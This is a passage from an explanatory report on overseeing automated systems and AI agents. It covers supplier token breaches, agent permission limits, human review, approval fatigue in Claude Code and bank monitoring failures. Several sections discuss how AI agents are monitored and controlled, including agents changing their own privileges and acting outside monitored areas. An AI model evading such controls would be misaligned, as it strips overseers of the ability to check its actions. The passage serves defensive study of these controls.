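Few companies had done the same, partly because it takes a lot of work. CyberScoop reports that setting up such restrictions is manual and often laborious, and that every supplier in the chain has to help. A company with forty connected applications has to get an up-to-date address list from each one. Many companies may also have seen no need for the restrictions. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) suggests that most customers thought of Drift as an approved Salesforce app, although their data had come to depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud account.

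### Context.ai and Vercel: one employee's click

Cloudflare had decided as a company to use Drift. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, was not a customer of Context.ai, the firm whose stolen token led to Vercel's breach in 2026. In June 2025, Context.ai began offering the public an "AI Office Suite", in which AI agents could make documents and act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this.

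In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud environment, hired investigators, told one customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai around February, though neither Context.ai's statement nor Vercel's mentions this.

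According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google work account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. Those systems held customers' environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read it back. The intruder decrypted unmarked variables belonging to what Vercel calls a limited subset of customers. A later review found a small number of additional accounts.

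Neither company explains in its statement how a token for an office application led to control of the whole Google account, so it is unclear whether a narrower grant would have stopped the intruder or only delayed them. Each company also has a reason to stress the other's part. Vercel begins its account with the compromise of Context.ai, and Context.ai points to the "Allow All" grant and to Vercel's settings. Both accounts can be true. Vercel could have required an administrator to approve new applications, and Context.ai could have warned every user in March that their tokens might have been in the environment it was shutting down.

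Default settings also mattered on Vercel's own platform, where a customer's database password was stored in readable form unless the customer marked it as sensitive. Vercel has since promised stronger defaults. It also warned customers that deleting their projects would not make them safe, because a stolen key still works until its owner replaces it.

In the Drift and AI Office Suite incidents, a person, not the AI, made the harmful decisions, using tokens that any connected application might have held. That both were AI products matters here mainly because an assistant that can act in many applications needs tokens for all of them, and whoever breaks into its supplier may find those tokens in one place.

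### Software that changes permissions

The program that reads the staff database and gives the refund team access to the refund tool can also change any employee's access to any system. Whoever controls this program can get every other permission at the company, which makes it a more valuable target than the refund software.

The program could also become a confused deputy without any break-in. A human resources clerk who can edit the "team" field in the staff database can't issue refunds, but if the clerk added a friend to the refund team, the program would give the friend refund access. The retailer should limit the program to adding and removing refund access, stop it from changing its own access, and have the refund team's manager confirm each new member. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise advise organisations to prohibit AI agents from changing their own privileges.

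Removing access when something looks wrong can do harm on a large scale. In April 2025 Microsoft, whose Entra service handles logins for many companies, found that it had mistakenly stored some users' login tokens in its own logs. It cancelled those tokens as a precaution, which set off alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. At companies whose rules automatically block an account after such an alert, many employees were locked out at once. Microsoft said it had no indication of unauthorised access to the tokens.

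The companies' lockout rules worked as configured, and each lockout would have been sensible if the alert behind it had been true. A manager who tests such a rule on past alerts will see false alarms one at a time. If one of the retailer's twelve checkers is wrongly locked out for a day, the other eleven still review 550 claims. But a fault at the login supplier can lock out all twelve, along with the administrators who would normally unlock them. The retailer needs at least two emergency administrator accounts that no automatic rule can block. Their passwords should be stored offline, and any use of the accounts should trigger an alarm.

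### The agencies' advice and an objection to it

The Five Eyes agencies want each AI agent to have its own identity and keys, with permissions limited to the resources, operations and time that its task requires. Its credentials should expire when the task is done, and a central system should check its authority at each request. People should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. The agencies also recommend more broadly that organisations use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

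The obvious objection is that this rules out much of what companies want from agents. Settling a refund involves a customer's money and personal data, so a strict reader would not let agents do it at all. Ordinary software already does many of the remaining tasks well. The agencies nearly concede this when they suggest that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value.

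Other parts of the guidance don't fit a strict reading of the low-risk rule. The agencies recommend that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, advice that an organisation limiting its agents to low-risk tasks would never need. They also recommend widening an agent's access in phases. It seems more reasonable to read the rule as a starting point that applies until security practices and standards mature. But the agencies don't say how to judge when that has happened, so a company that wants to move faster can claim to be following the advice.

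Risk also depends partly on permissions, whereas the objection treats it as a fixed property of the task. An agent that can send £5,000 to any card is dangerous, but one that can only refund £20 once per order, to the card that paid for it, could hardly do serious damage by itself, though many small errors would still add up. If the agent only gathers evidence and a fixed rule decides on payment, the agent needs only read access. This keeps much of the benefit, because collecting order histories and courier records probably takes a checker the most time. The agencies might still call the task sensitive because the agent reads personal data, and the retailer would have to limit that access to the customer whose claim is being handled.

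### Comparing the remedies at the refund service

Suppose someone steals the refund software's key, cannot renew it once it expires, and sends one refund a second. The table shows the most the thief could pay out in the first hour under different controls.

| Control on the refund account | Most the thief could pay out in an hour | Main cost to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent key, £5,000 a refund | £18 million | None until something goes wrong |
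| Key that expires after 15 minutes, £5,000 a refund | £4.5 million | Refunds stop if automatic renewal fails |
| Permanent key, £200 a refund | £720,000 | Staff need another way to pay larger refunds |
| Key that expires after 15 minutes, £200 a refund | £180,000 | Both of the above |
| Permanent key, £200 a refund, and a check that each refund matches an open claim | About £144,000 for claims of average size | Someone must build and run the check, and refunds stop if it fails |
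| Permanent key that works only from the retailer's own network | Nothing, unless the thief is inside that network | Staff must update the address list whenever the network changes |

The retailer should narrow the key's scope first. This takes one change at the payment provider, and the software already sends claims above £200 to staff. A thief with a permanent key limited to £200 would need more than six hours to pay out as much as one with a fifteen-minute key limited to £5,000. The retailer should also restrict refunds to the card that paid for the order, so that a thief who has bought nothing can't collect the money. Some suppliers offer only coarse permissions, such as reading everything or changing everything. The retailer then has to put its own small program between the refund software and the supplier, and keep the powerful key in that program.

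Short-lived tokens work best against slow intruders. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. The intruder had first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and copied the support cases about four and a half days later. A weekly replacement at a random time would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling between the login and the copying. Even then, an intruder still inside the supplier's systems might have stolen the new token as well. A faster intruder could have taken the same data within minutes of logging in. Expiry also does little if the thief has the refresh token, as in the Drift case, unless the service ties that token to a place or a device.

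Okta recommends tying tokens to the application that uses them, in addition to using address lists. In one method, the application must prove that it holds a secret key each time it uses the token, so a copied token is useless by itself. The supplier must store the key separately from its tokens, because a thief who steals both can use the tokens.

Giving each system a separate identity makes its key easier to cancel, although it does not reduce what the key can do. If the refund software and the lost-parcel script shared an account, the retailer could not cut off a misbehaving script without also stopping nearly 20,000 refunds a day. A manager would hesitate, and the losses would continue in the meantime. The drawback is having more accounts to track, each with an owner who may leave. An organisation with hundreds of short-lived agents would need software to create and delete their accounts,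 and that software would hold broad permissions.

The check at each action addresses a weakness in another of the agencies' scenarios, in which an agent that sorts support tickets gets its authorisation at start-up and keeps relying on it after an attacker has compromised one of its components. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. At the retailer, a check before each payment could confirm that the order has an open claim, that the amount does not exceed the price, and that nobody has already refunded it. A thief could then pay only the 5,000 or so claims waiting for proof and the 833 that arrive in an average hour. At one refund a second, the thief could still pay 3,600 of them in the first hour, which is £144,000 at the average of £40 each, or more if the thief starts with the largest. The check works only if the refund software cannot open claims itself,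 because a thief with its key could otherwise create claims and then pay them.

The retailer's bluntest remedy against outside agents is to block every new application from employees' work accounts until an administrator approves it. That setting might have stopped the Vercel employee from granting "Allow All" permissions. Administrators then have a queue of requests to review, and some impatient employees will copy documents into the tool by hand, where the company has even less control over them. Vercel's experience suggests that these drawbacks are worth accepting for work accounts, at least when an application asks for broad access.

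The retailer would do better to let customers' AI assistants file claims, with the same rights and checks as the customers they represent, than to turn them away. If it banned assistants, it would lose some honest customers, including people with disabilities who rely on an assistant to fill in forms. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because an assistant that works through a customer's browser looks much like the customer.

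None of these controls would have caught the mistyped threshold of 2.0, because the software paid the improper claims with its own key and most of them were far below £200. Someone still has to look at such claims to see that they are improper.

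## Deciding what people should review

The retailer's twelve checkers can properly review 600 of the 20,000 claims that arrive each day. Managers have to decide which 600 to review, and whether to do so before or after the claims are paid.

Requiring a person to approve each action beforehand can stop any kind of mistake before it causes a loss, including one the software would never flag. It is also the most expensive kind of review, since the retailer would need 400 checkers to approve every refund. It suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as a refund above £200 or adding someone to the refund team.

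In a review of exceptions, people see only the doubtful cases, such as claims in the middle band of fraud scores. A checker can stop an improper claim before the retailer pays it, often on the same day if the queue is short. But checkers never see the 40 improper claims a day that the retailer's detector misses. When the threshold was mistyped as 2.0, they had nothing to review.

Reviewing a sample of claims afterwards can expose a bad rule or a wrong setting, because the sample includes claims that the software never flagged. However, the retailer has already paid by the time someone has drawn the sample and worked through it. The sample also needs to be larger when errors are rarer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people whose cases are not in the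 sample may suffer an error that nobody notices.

An appeal starts with the person affected, who may know facts that the organisation never had. Appeals catch only false alarms, because people don't appeal against refunds they should not have received. Appeals can take months, and few people make them. According to PBS News Hour, US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them.

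### Michigan's fraud findings with and without an investigator

Organisations rarely publish error rates for the same kind of decision made with and without human involvement. Michigan's unemployment agency did so in 2017, after wrongly accusing tens of thousands of people of fraud.

From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to search for fraud. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs how it worked from court documents and interviews with lawyers. MiDAS compared the records of employers and claimants and flagged people for possible fraud. It then sent each of them a questionnaire, but to a mailbox on the benefits website that they might have had no reason to check. They had ten days to reply before they received a letter saying they had been charged with fraud. They then had thirty days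 to appeal before the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. When the agency introduced MiDAS, it laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

One woman was paid every two weeks for a part-time job. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS recorded the mismatch as fraud. Northern Express reports that it took her a year and a half to clear her name, and that she learned what the accusation was based on only at the end.

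The state later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period. Its Talent Investment Agency reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). MiDAS alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the state reversed 85% of the fraud findings, or about 34,200. MiDAS had flagged another 22,589 cases and referred them to investigators, and the state reversed 44% of those, or about 9,900. The 93% figure in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

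Cases were not randomly assigned, and the two groups may have differed from the start, so the figures don't show that investigators halved the error rate. MiDAS may have decided alone mainly when a claimant had not answered the questionnaire, and many of those people had probably never seen it. It may also have referred the harder cases to investigators, in which case the figures understate how much the investigators helped. In addition, the state was reviewing its own work after a public scandal, and its staff may have been more willing to overturn a computer's decision than a colleague's.

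In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. So MiDAS was often right that the records disagreed but wrong about why. An investigator can ask a claimant how she worked out her weekly pay, which is a good reason to expect that investigators helped, whatever the exact size of the effect. Even so, 44% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud, and a manager told that an investigator was involved in those cases would probably have felt reassured.

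Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and the other 62,784 stood until the state reviewed them. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) says that only trained staff have made them since.

The state set out to refund more than $20.8 million. Claimants also sued, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (*Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). According to Bridge Michigan (2024), about 3,200 people shared it, although the state's review had covered 49,910. The difference is partly due to a 2019 ruling (State of Michigan, 2022) that allowed claims only from people whose money the state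 had first taken on or after March 9, 2015, so many of those accused in the system's first year were too late to claim.

### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

The Michigan figures don't show how carefully the investigators read each file. Reporters obtained records of how long reviewers took at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers.

Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check certain bills after treatment. Software compares the test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis code. If the pair is on Cigna's approved list, the software pays. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. Internal documents showed an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, or about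 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors signed in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Cigna called the story riddled with errors. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that the software pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that the patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Patients have sued. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but gives no other figure. It also says that its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. No trial has tested either account. The judge has dismissed one claim and let parts of two others proceed. The lawyers were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation and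 [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

Cigna is partly right that the codes decide the matter. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a program can match the codes as well as a doctor can. In that case, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and PxDx belongs on a list of automated decisions. A doctor who sees only the codes also can't tell when the policy is wrong for a particular patient.

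Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was such a patient. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Van Terheyden was unusually persistent, and one internal document shows that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

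### Why people agree with the software

Lack of time is only part of the problem, because careful people also tend to accept automated advice. In an experiment published in 2023 and described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 study, also described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. Wrong recommendations did the most harm when they came with simple, limited explanations, so a short reason beside a score may make checkers less careful.

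The third experiment, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from one that was not, and some worked without AI recommendations. People were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers may therefore not protect customers from a rule that saves the company money.

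If software is right 98 times in 100, a person who always agrees with it will do well on average. But an organisation pays reviewers to find the other two cases, and a reviewer who always agrees will miss both.

Anthropic has measured the habit on a large scale in Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. The agent originally asked users before running a command or changing a file, unless they had chosen otherwise. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. The approval rate was 93% earlier in 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

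Most of the commands were probably harmless, as Anthropic concedes, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. In results relayed by Hyrax, a software blog, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A classifier, a separate model that checks whether each command is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall during the session.

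Anthropic used these figures to justify letting the classifier replace most prompts, so it had an interest in the result. A catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate, because a program that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. And testers have less to lose than people working on their own files. But none of this easily explains the fall from 17% to 5% within a session, which is the most useful finding for the retailer because a checker may be much less alert on her fiftieth claim of the day than on her first.

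Users were far more critical of plans, in which the agent describes a whole task before starting it, and rejected 39% of them. This may be because plans tell people more than single commands do, so people read them instead of clicking through, or because plans give people more to disagree about. Either way, a person asked to approve "refund everyone whose order was on the lorry that burned" can judge the idea, the number of customers and the total amount, and will probably judge them better than someone approving 300 refunds one by one.

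Experienced users also supervise differently. Resilient Cyber reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by about 750 sessions. jc-aiwiki, a summary of the same research, adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of cases compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving each step and instead step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic attributes the change to growing trust, but acknowledges in the study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked.

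People come to ignore repeated warnings, just as they do approval prompts. In 2022, for example, a Citigroup trader dismissed a list of warnings before a mistaken share sale.

### Four minutes for each claim, or nine

The retailer's detector flags 1,340 claims a day, of which 360 are improper. A proper check takes nine minutes, including reading the customer's history and looking up the courier's record. Twelve checkers working seven and a half hours each have 5,400 minutes in total, enough for 600 proper checks or about four minutes on every flagged claim.

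Many managers would choose the four-minute check, because then the retailer can say a person reviews every flagged claim. Suppose a four-minute check catches half of the improper claims and wrongly refuses 5% of the proper ones, while a nine-minute check is always right. As before, missing an improper claim costs the average refund of £40, and refusing a proper one costs £10. If the checkers instead do 600 nine-minute checks, the retailer pays the other 740 claims unchecked.

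The result then depends on which 600 claims they check. It is best to check those with the largest expected loss, which is the probability that a claim is improper multiplied by its amount. A £180 claim with a 20% chance of being improper has an expected loss of £36, while a £15 claim with a 60% chance has an expected loss of £9, so the £180 claim comes first even though it is less likely to be improper. Suppose the 600 claims with the largest expected losses include 270 of the 360 improper ones.

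| | All 1,340 claims, 4 minutes each | 600 chosen at random, 9 minutes each | 600 with the largest expected loss, 9 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper claims caught | 180 | 161 | 270 |
| Improper claims paid | 180 (£7,200) | 199 (£7,960) | 90 (£3,600) |
| Proper claims refused | 49 (£490) | 0 | 0 |
| Total cost a day | £7,690 | £7,960 | £3,600 |

The £3,600 estimate is probably too high, because ranking by expected loss tends to leave the smaller claims unchecked. Refusing all 740 unchecked claims would be worse than paying them, since refusing the 650 proper ones would cost £6,500.

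The comparison depends on a guess that a hasty check catches half of the improper claims. If it caught more than about 78%, checking everything would be cheaper. The retailer can test this guess by having a second person spend nine minutes on some of the claims that a colleague has already checked in four. Without that test, a manager has only the number of claims reviewed, which rises when people rush.

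Choosing claims by expected loss has two weaknesses. Fraudsters may notice that small claims go through and send more of them, so the checkers should spend part of each day on claims picked at random from those not already chosen. The ranking also covers only the retailer's losses, so it omits the claims that the software closes unpaid after fourteen days. If one of the twelve checkers moved to those claims, the retailer would give up the day's fifty least valuable fraud checks but learn for the first time how many honest customers it fails to pay.

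### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective review from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a working way to intervene, the information to judge the decision, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job. The EDPS adds that organisations must provide enough time and training, and that reviewers need feedback about errors, including from the people affected.

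Checkers should have some information that the software did not use. With only the fraud score and the same order history, they can only repeat the calculation less accurately. A call to the courier may reveal that the driver left forty parcels at the wrong address. It also helps if checkers record their own opinion before they see the score, as the EDPS suggests for tasks that aren't urgent. This takes longer, but it shows the retailer how often checkers who first disagreed with the score then accepted it.

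Reviewers who are allowed to overrule a system also need the time, guidance and managerial support to do so. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but according to the EDPS they had too much work and too little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A low rate of overruling may therefore mean either that reviewers agree with the system or that they defer to it. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which may be often enough for its score to count as a decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

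An organisation can assess the condition about intentions by examining the targets it sets. The EDPS reports that many Robodebt employees processed debt notices without proper review, partly because management measured them on volume. If the retailer pays its checkers a bonus for each closed claim, it should expect them to put closing claims ahead of reviewing them properly.

Feedback is the condition that fraud checkers are most likely to lack. A checker who pays an improper claim usually hears nothing more about it, and one who refuses an honest customer hears only if the customer complains. Airport security partly solves this problem with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they spotted each one. The retailer could plant twelve false claims a day among the 600, using 2% of its capacity,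 provided that the planted claims were impossible to pay. After twenty working days it would have results for 240 claims whose right answer it knew in advance. It could then compare results from the first and last hours of a shift, and from four-minute and nine-minute checks.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes several of these conditions compulsory for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm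 a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for the uses listed in the Act, which include benefits but not refund checks, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on the number of cases per reviewer, so an agency could provide every control the article requires and still give its staff four minutes for a review that needs nine.

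### The case against adding reviewers

Some researchers think a reviewer can make an automated system worse, because the organisation gains someone to blame without reducing its errors. Madeleine Elish, whom the EDPS cites, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the person takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

This would happen easily at the retailer. A checker with four minutes to review a claim approves an improper one for £190. The log records her name, the time and her decision, but not that a manager had halved the time allowed for each check. An investigator who starts from the log will recommend more training for the checker. Managers may also test a new rule less thoroughly if they expect the checkers to catch its mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty, which is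 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to confirm that the machine is doing it well.

Another objection is the expense of human review. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that having doctors review each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more doctors. The retailer might also gain more from improving its detector than from adding staff. Halving the detector's false alarm rate would remove 490 proper claims a day from the queue, almost as many as ten checkers can review in a day.

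The EDPS accepts much of this. It says human review cannot repair a defective system and should be one safeguard among several. To deal with the problem of blame, it proposes investigating why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle, instead of asking why a particular person missed one. The retailer can make that investigation easier by recording with each decision how long the checker had and what she could see, and by naming the manager who set the workload.

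There are still good reasons to have human reviewers. Michigan removed people from most of its fraud findings and later reversed 85% of the findings made without them, and a computer comparing wage records cannot discover whether someone meant to lie. But new reviewers have to be good enough to justify their cost. The retailer would need fifteen more checkers to give all 1,340 flagged claims nine minutes each. At £3 a review, the extra 740 checks would cost £2,220 a day and could prevent at most £3,600 in improper refunds. The new checkers would have to catch at least 62% of the improper claims in their share of the queue to cover their cost.

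## Detecting harm that looks like normal operation

Each day the retailer's software pays the 18,660 claims that its detector has not flagged. Forty of them are improper, and they cost £1,600 a day, or £584,000 a year, without setting off an alert. The figure of 40 is given in this example, but the retailer's managers could not look it up, because their records don't distinguish these claims from honest ones.

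### Why there is no alert

A false claim looks the same in the log as an honest one, because the software was allowed to pay both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem with stolen identities. Detection tools are usually tuned to normal behaviour, so they may not detect an intruder using a trusted agent's identity.

Software that looks for unusual activity learns what is usual from past data, which may already contain the error. If the retailer had entered its threshold as 2.0 on the day it installed the detector, zero flags a day would count as normal. TD Bank discovered a fault of this kind in July 2023. Its records listed the United States as the destination of some wire transfers that had gone abroad. This affected 7.31% of outgoing international wires that June, and rules about high-risk countries missed some of them. According to the *Consent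 Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, the bank believed the fault had existed "since day 1", possibly for ten years. An alarm for sudden changes would not have caught this because the figures had never been right, and the correction would have looked abnormal instead.

An organisation may also learn the outcome of only some of its decisions, a problem known as selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court can find out whether a defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, so a program that predicts well for them may be wrong about the rest. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the evaluation data come from the same decision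 system that people are trying to improve.

The retailer's staff check only the claims that the detector flags. Suppose fraudsters change their methods and the detector's catch rate falls from 90% to 45%. It now flags 180 improper claims a day instead of 360, so fraud appears to have halved in the monthly report. Meanwhile, the number of improper claims paid automatically rises from 40 to 220 a day. If the retailer then retrains the detector on the claims its staff have checked, the training data will omit the improper claims that were paid automatically.

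Finally, people tend to take the absence of alerts as good news. It is very weak evidence when harm is rare. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of improper claims that the detector catches, and *f* the share of proper claims that it wrongly flags. The probability that an unflagged claim is proper is

(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *d*)].

For the retailer's detector this comes to 99.8%. If the detector flagged nothing, the figure would still be 98%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about computer break-ins, which are much rarer than false refund claims. In his example only 20 log records in a million belong to an intrusion, so a record with no alarm is innocent at least 99.998% of the time, even if the detector catches nothing. A manager who checks a few unflagged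 cases will probably find nothing wrong, whether or not the detector works.

### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

American banks must look for suspicious transactions and report them to FinCEN. TD Bank's software compared transactions with a set of rules and raised an alert when one matched. But 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the criminal case, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, one of them with the help of five employees. In its announcement of a separate civil penalty, FinCEN says the bank failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

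One of the largest gaps was in monitoring domestic payments over the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries wages, benefits and bill payments between American banks. Staff proposed a rule for these payments in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 recorded "no active ACH monitoring" for domestic payments. Later assessments listed ACH as covered, although the system covered only international ACH payments, a small part of the total. FinCEN says this mistake lasted because the bank never traced or tested which types of transaction its system covered. Anyone who relied on the later assessments would have taken the lack of alerts on domestic payments to mean that few were suspicious.

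Ignorance explains only part of this. The Justice Department says TD excluded the payments intentionally, and FinCEN describes managers who knew of gaps and did not tell the board. (TD admits the facts in its plea agreements and neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's account.) Managers also seem to have regarded alerts mainly as an expense. After auditors found in 2018 that the system did not monitor every country the bank considered high-risk, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of alerts. Staff could remove countries from monitoring but not add any. Each extra alert takes up an investigator's time, while a missed case costs the bank nothing that month, so a manager on a fixed budget is tempted to adjust the rules only to reduce alerts.

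The full size of the gap became clear when TD prepared to replace the software. In summer 2023, a consultant warned that the new system would raise many more alerts, partly because it would cover more transactions. Over a five-and-a-half-month test period, it would have monitored about $1 trillion more in wires than the old one. A senior manager replied, "WOW, there is a significant difference". Executives saw at least four presentations on the difference between August 2023 and February 2024, but the bank began to reduce the risk only after a regulator learned of the gaps. By then, domestic ACH payments had gone almost entirely unmonitored for more than eleven years.

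### Starling's seven months without an alert

From July 2017 to January 2023, software at Starling Bank, a British bank that operates through a phone app, compared customers with only a fraction of the UK's public list of people under financial sanctions, a fault that managers could have found in an afternoon. UK law forbids banks to provide services to anyone on the list. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a wrong setting limited the comparison to listed people with UK citizenship or residency, so the software checked only 39 of the 3,088 names.

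Starling's compliance staff found the problem when they reviewed the whole screening process and noticed that the system had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers since July 1, 2022. The bank had about 3.5 million active customers. Even if none of them were sanctioned, some should have had names similar to those on the sanctions list, so seven months without an alert should have looked suspicious. But Starling produced no regular reports on the number of alerts and had no formal method for testing the screening system after installing it.

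Almost two years earlier, in March 2021, the FCA had told Starling that it was screening customers only against people known to live in or have links to the UK, although the bank had committed in its policy to much broader screening. Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to Britain without the authorities' knowledge. The bank apparently treated the narrow screening as a choice about risk, which may be why nobody checked how the software had come to work that way.

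Starling corrected the setting in February 2023 and rescreened all its active customers within two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts. The bank found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account, and a later review of almost 4 million payments found several potential breaches. The known harm is small compared with TD's. The FCA fined Starling £29 million, partly for opening accounts for high-risk customers after it had agreed not to.

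### What anomaly detection misses

Many companies would respond to such cases by buying software that flags unusual activity. This software works well when harm is sudden and large, as when someone uses a stolen key to issue one refund a second, but it is much less useful against rare harm that resembles ordinary work.

Axelsson shows why with a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one innocent record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson thinks a security officer would soon learn to ignore all such alarms. His figures are reasonable assumptions, not measurements, so they do not show how any particular product performs. The argument depends only on intrusions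 being very rare, which is hard to dispute.

Suppose the retailer buys such a detector for the 18,660 claims that its first one didn't flag. If it flags 1% of the proper claims, the checkers get 186 extra proper claims a day. Each check costs £3, so the new detector would have to catch at least 16 of the 40 improper claims to cover the checkers' time. That would be difficult, because the first detector has already removed the claims that look most suspicious.

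*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals. Waiting may work when a company can keep watching a suspected hacker, but a refund is harder to recover once it has reached a customer's card.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that AI agents also make monitoring harder because they can work faster than people can watch them, produce long and repetitive logs, and may use tools that operate outside the monitored area. The agencies recommend using several independent monitors to compare an agent's reports with system logs that the agent cannot write to. This seems sensible because if the retailer's agent reports that a courier confirmed a loss, for example, another program can look for the confirmation in the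 courier's own records. But the agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios and don't report how often monitors catch harmful actions in ordinary deployments, so a company cannot use the advice to estimate how many its own monitors would miss.

### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, the retailer selects claims with equal probability from all those the software has paid and gives them the full nine-minute check. This can find any improper claim that a careful checker would recognise, including kinds of fraud that no rule covers, but it takes many checks.

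| Claims sampled from one day | Chance of finding at least one of the 40 improper claims | Improper claims there could still be if the sample is clean | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12% | Up to about 5%, or 933 a day | 9 hours |
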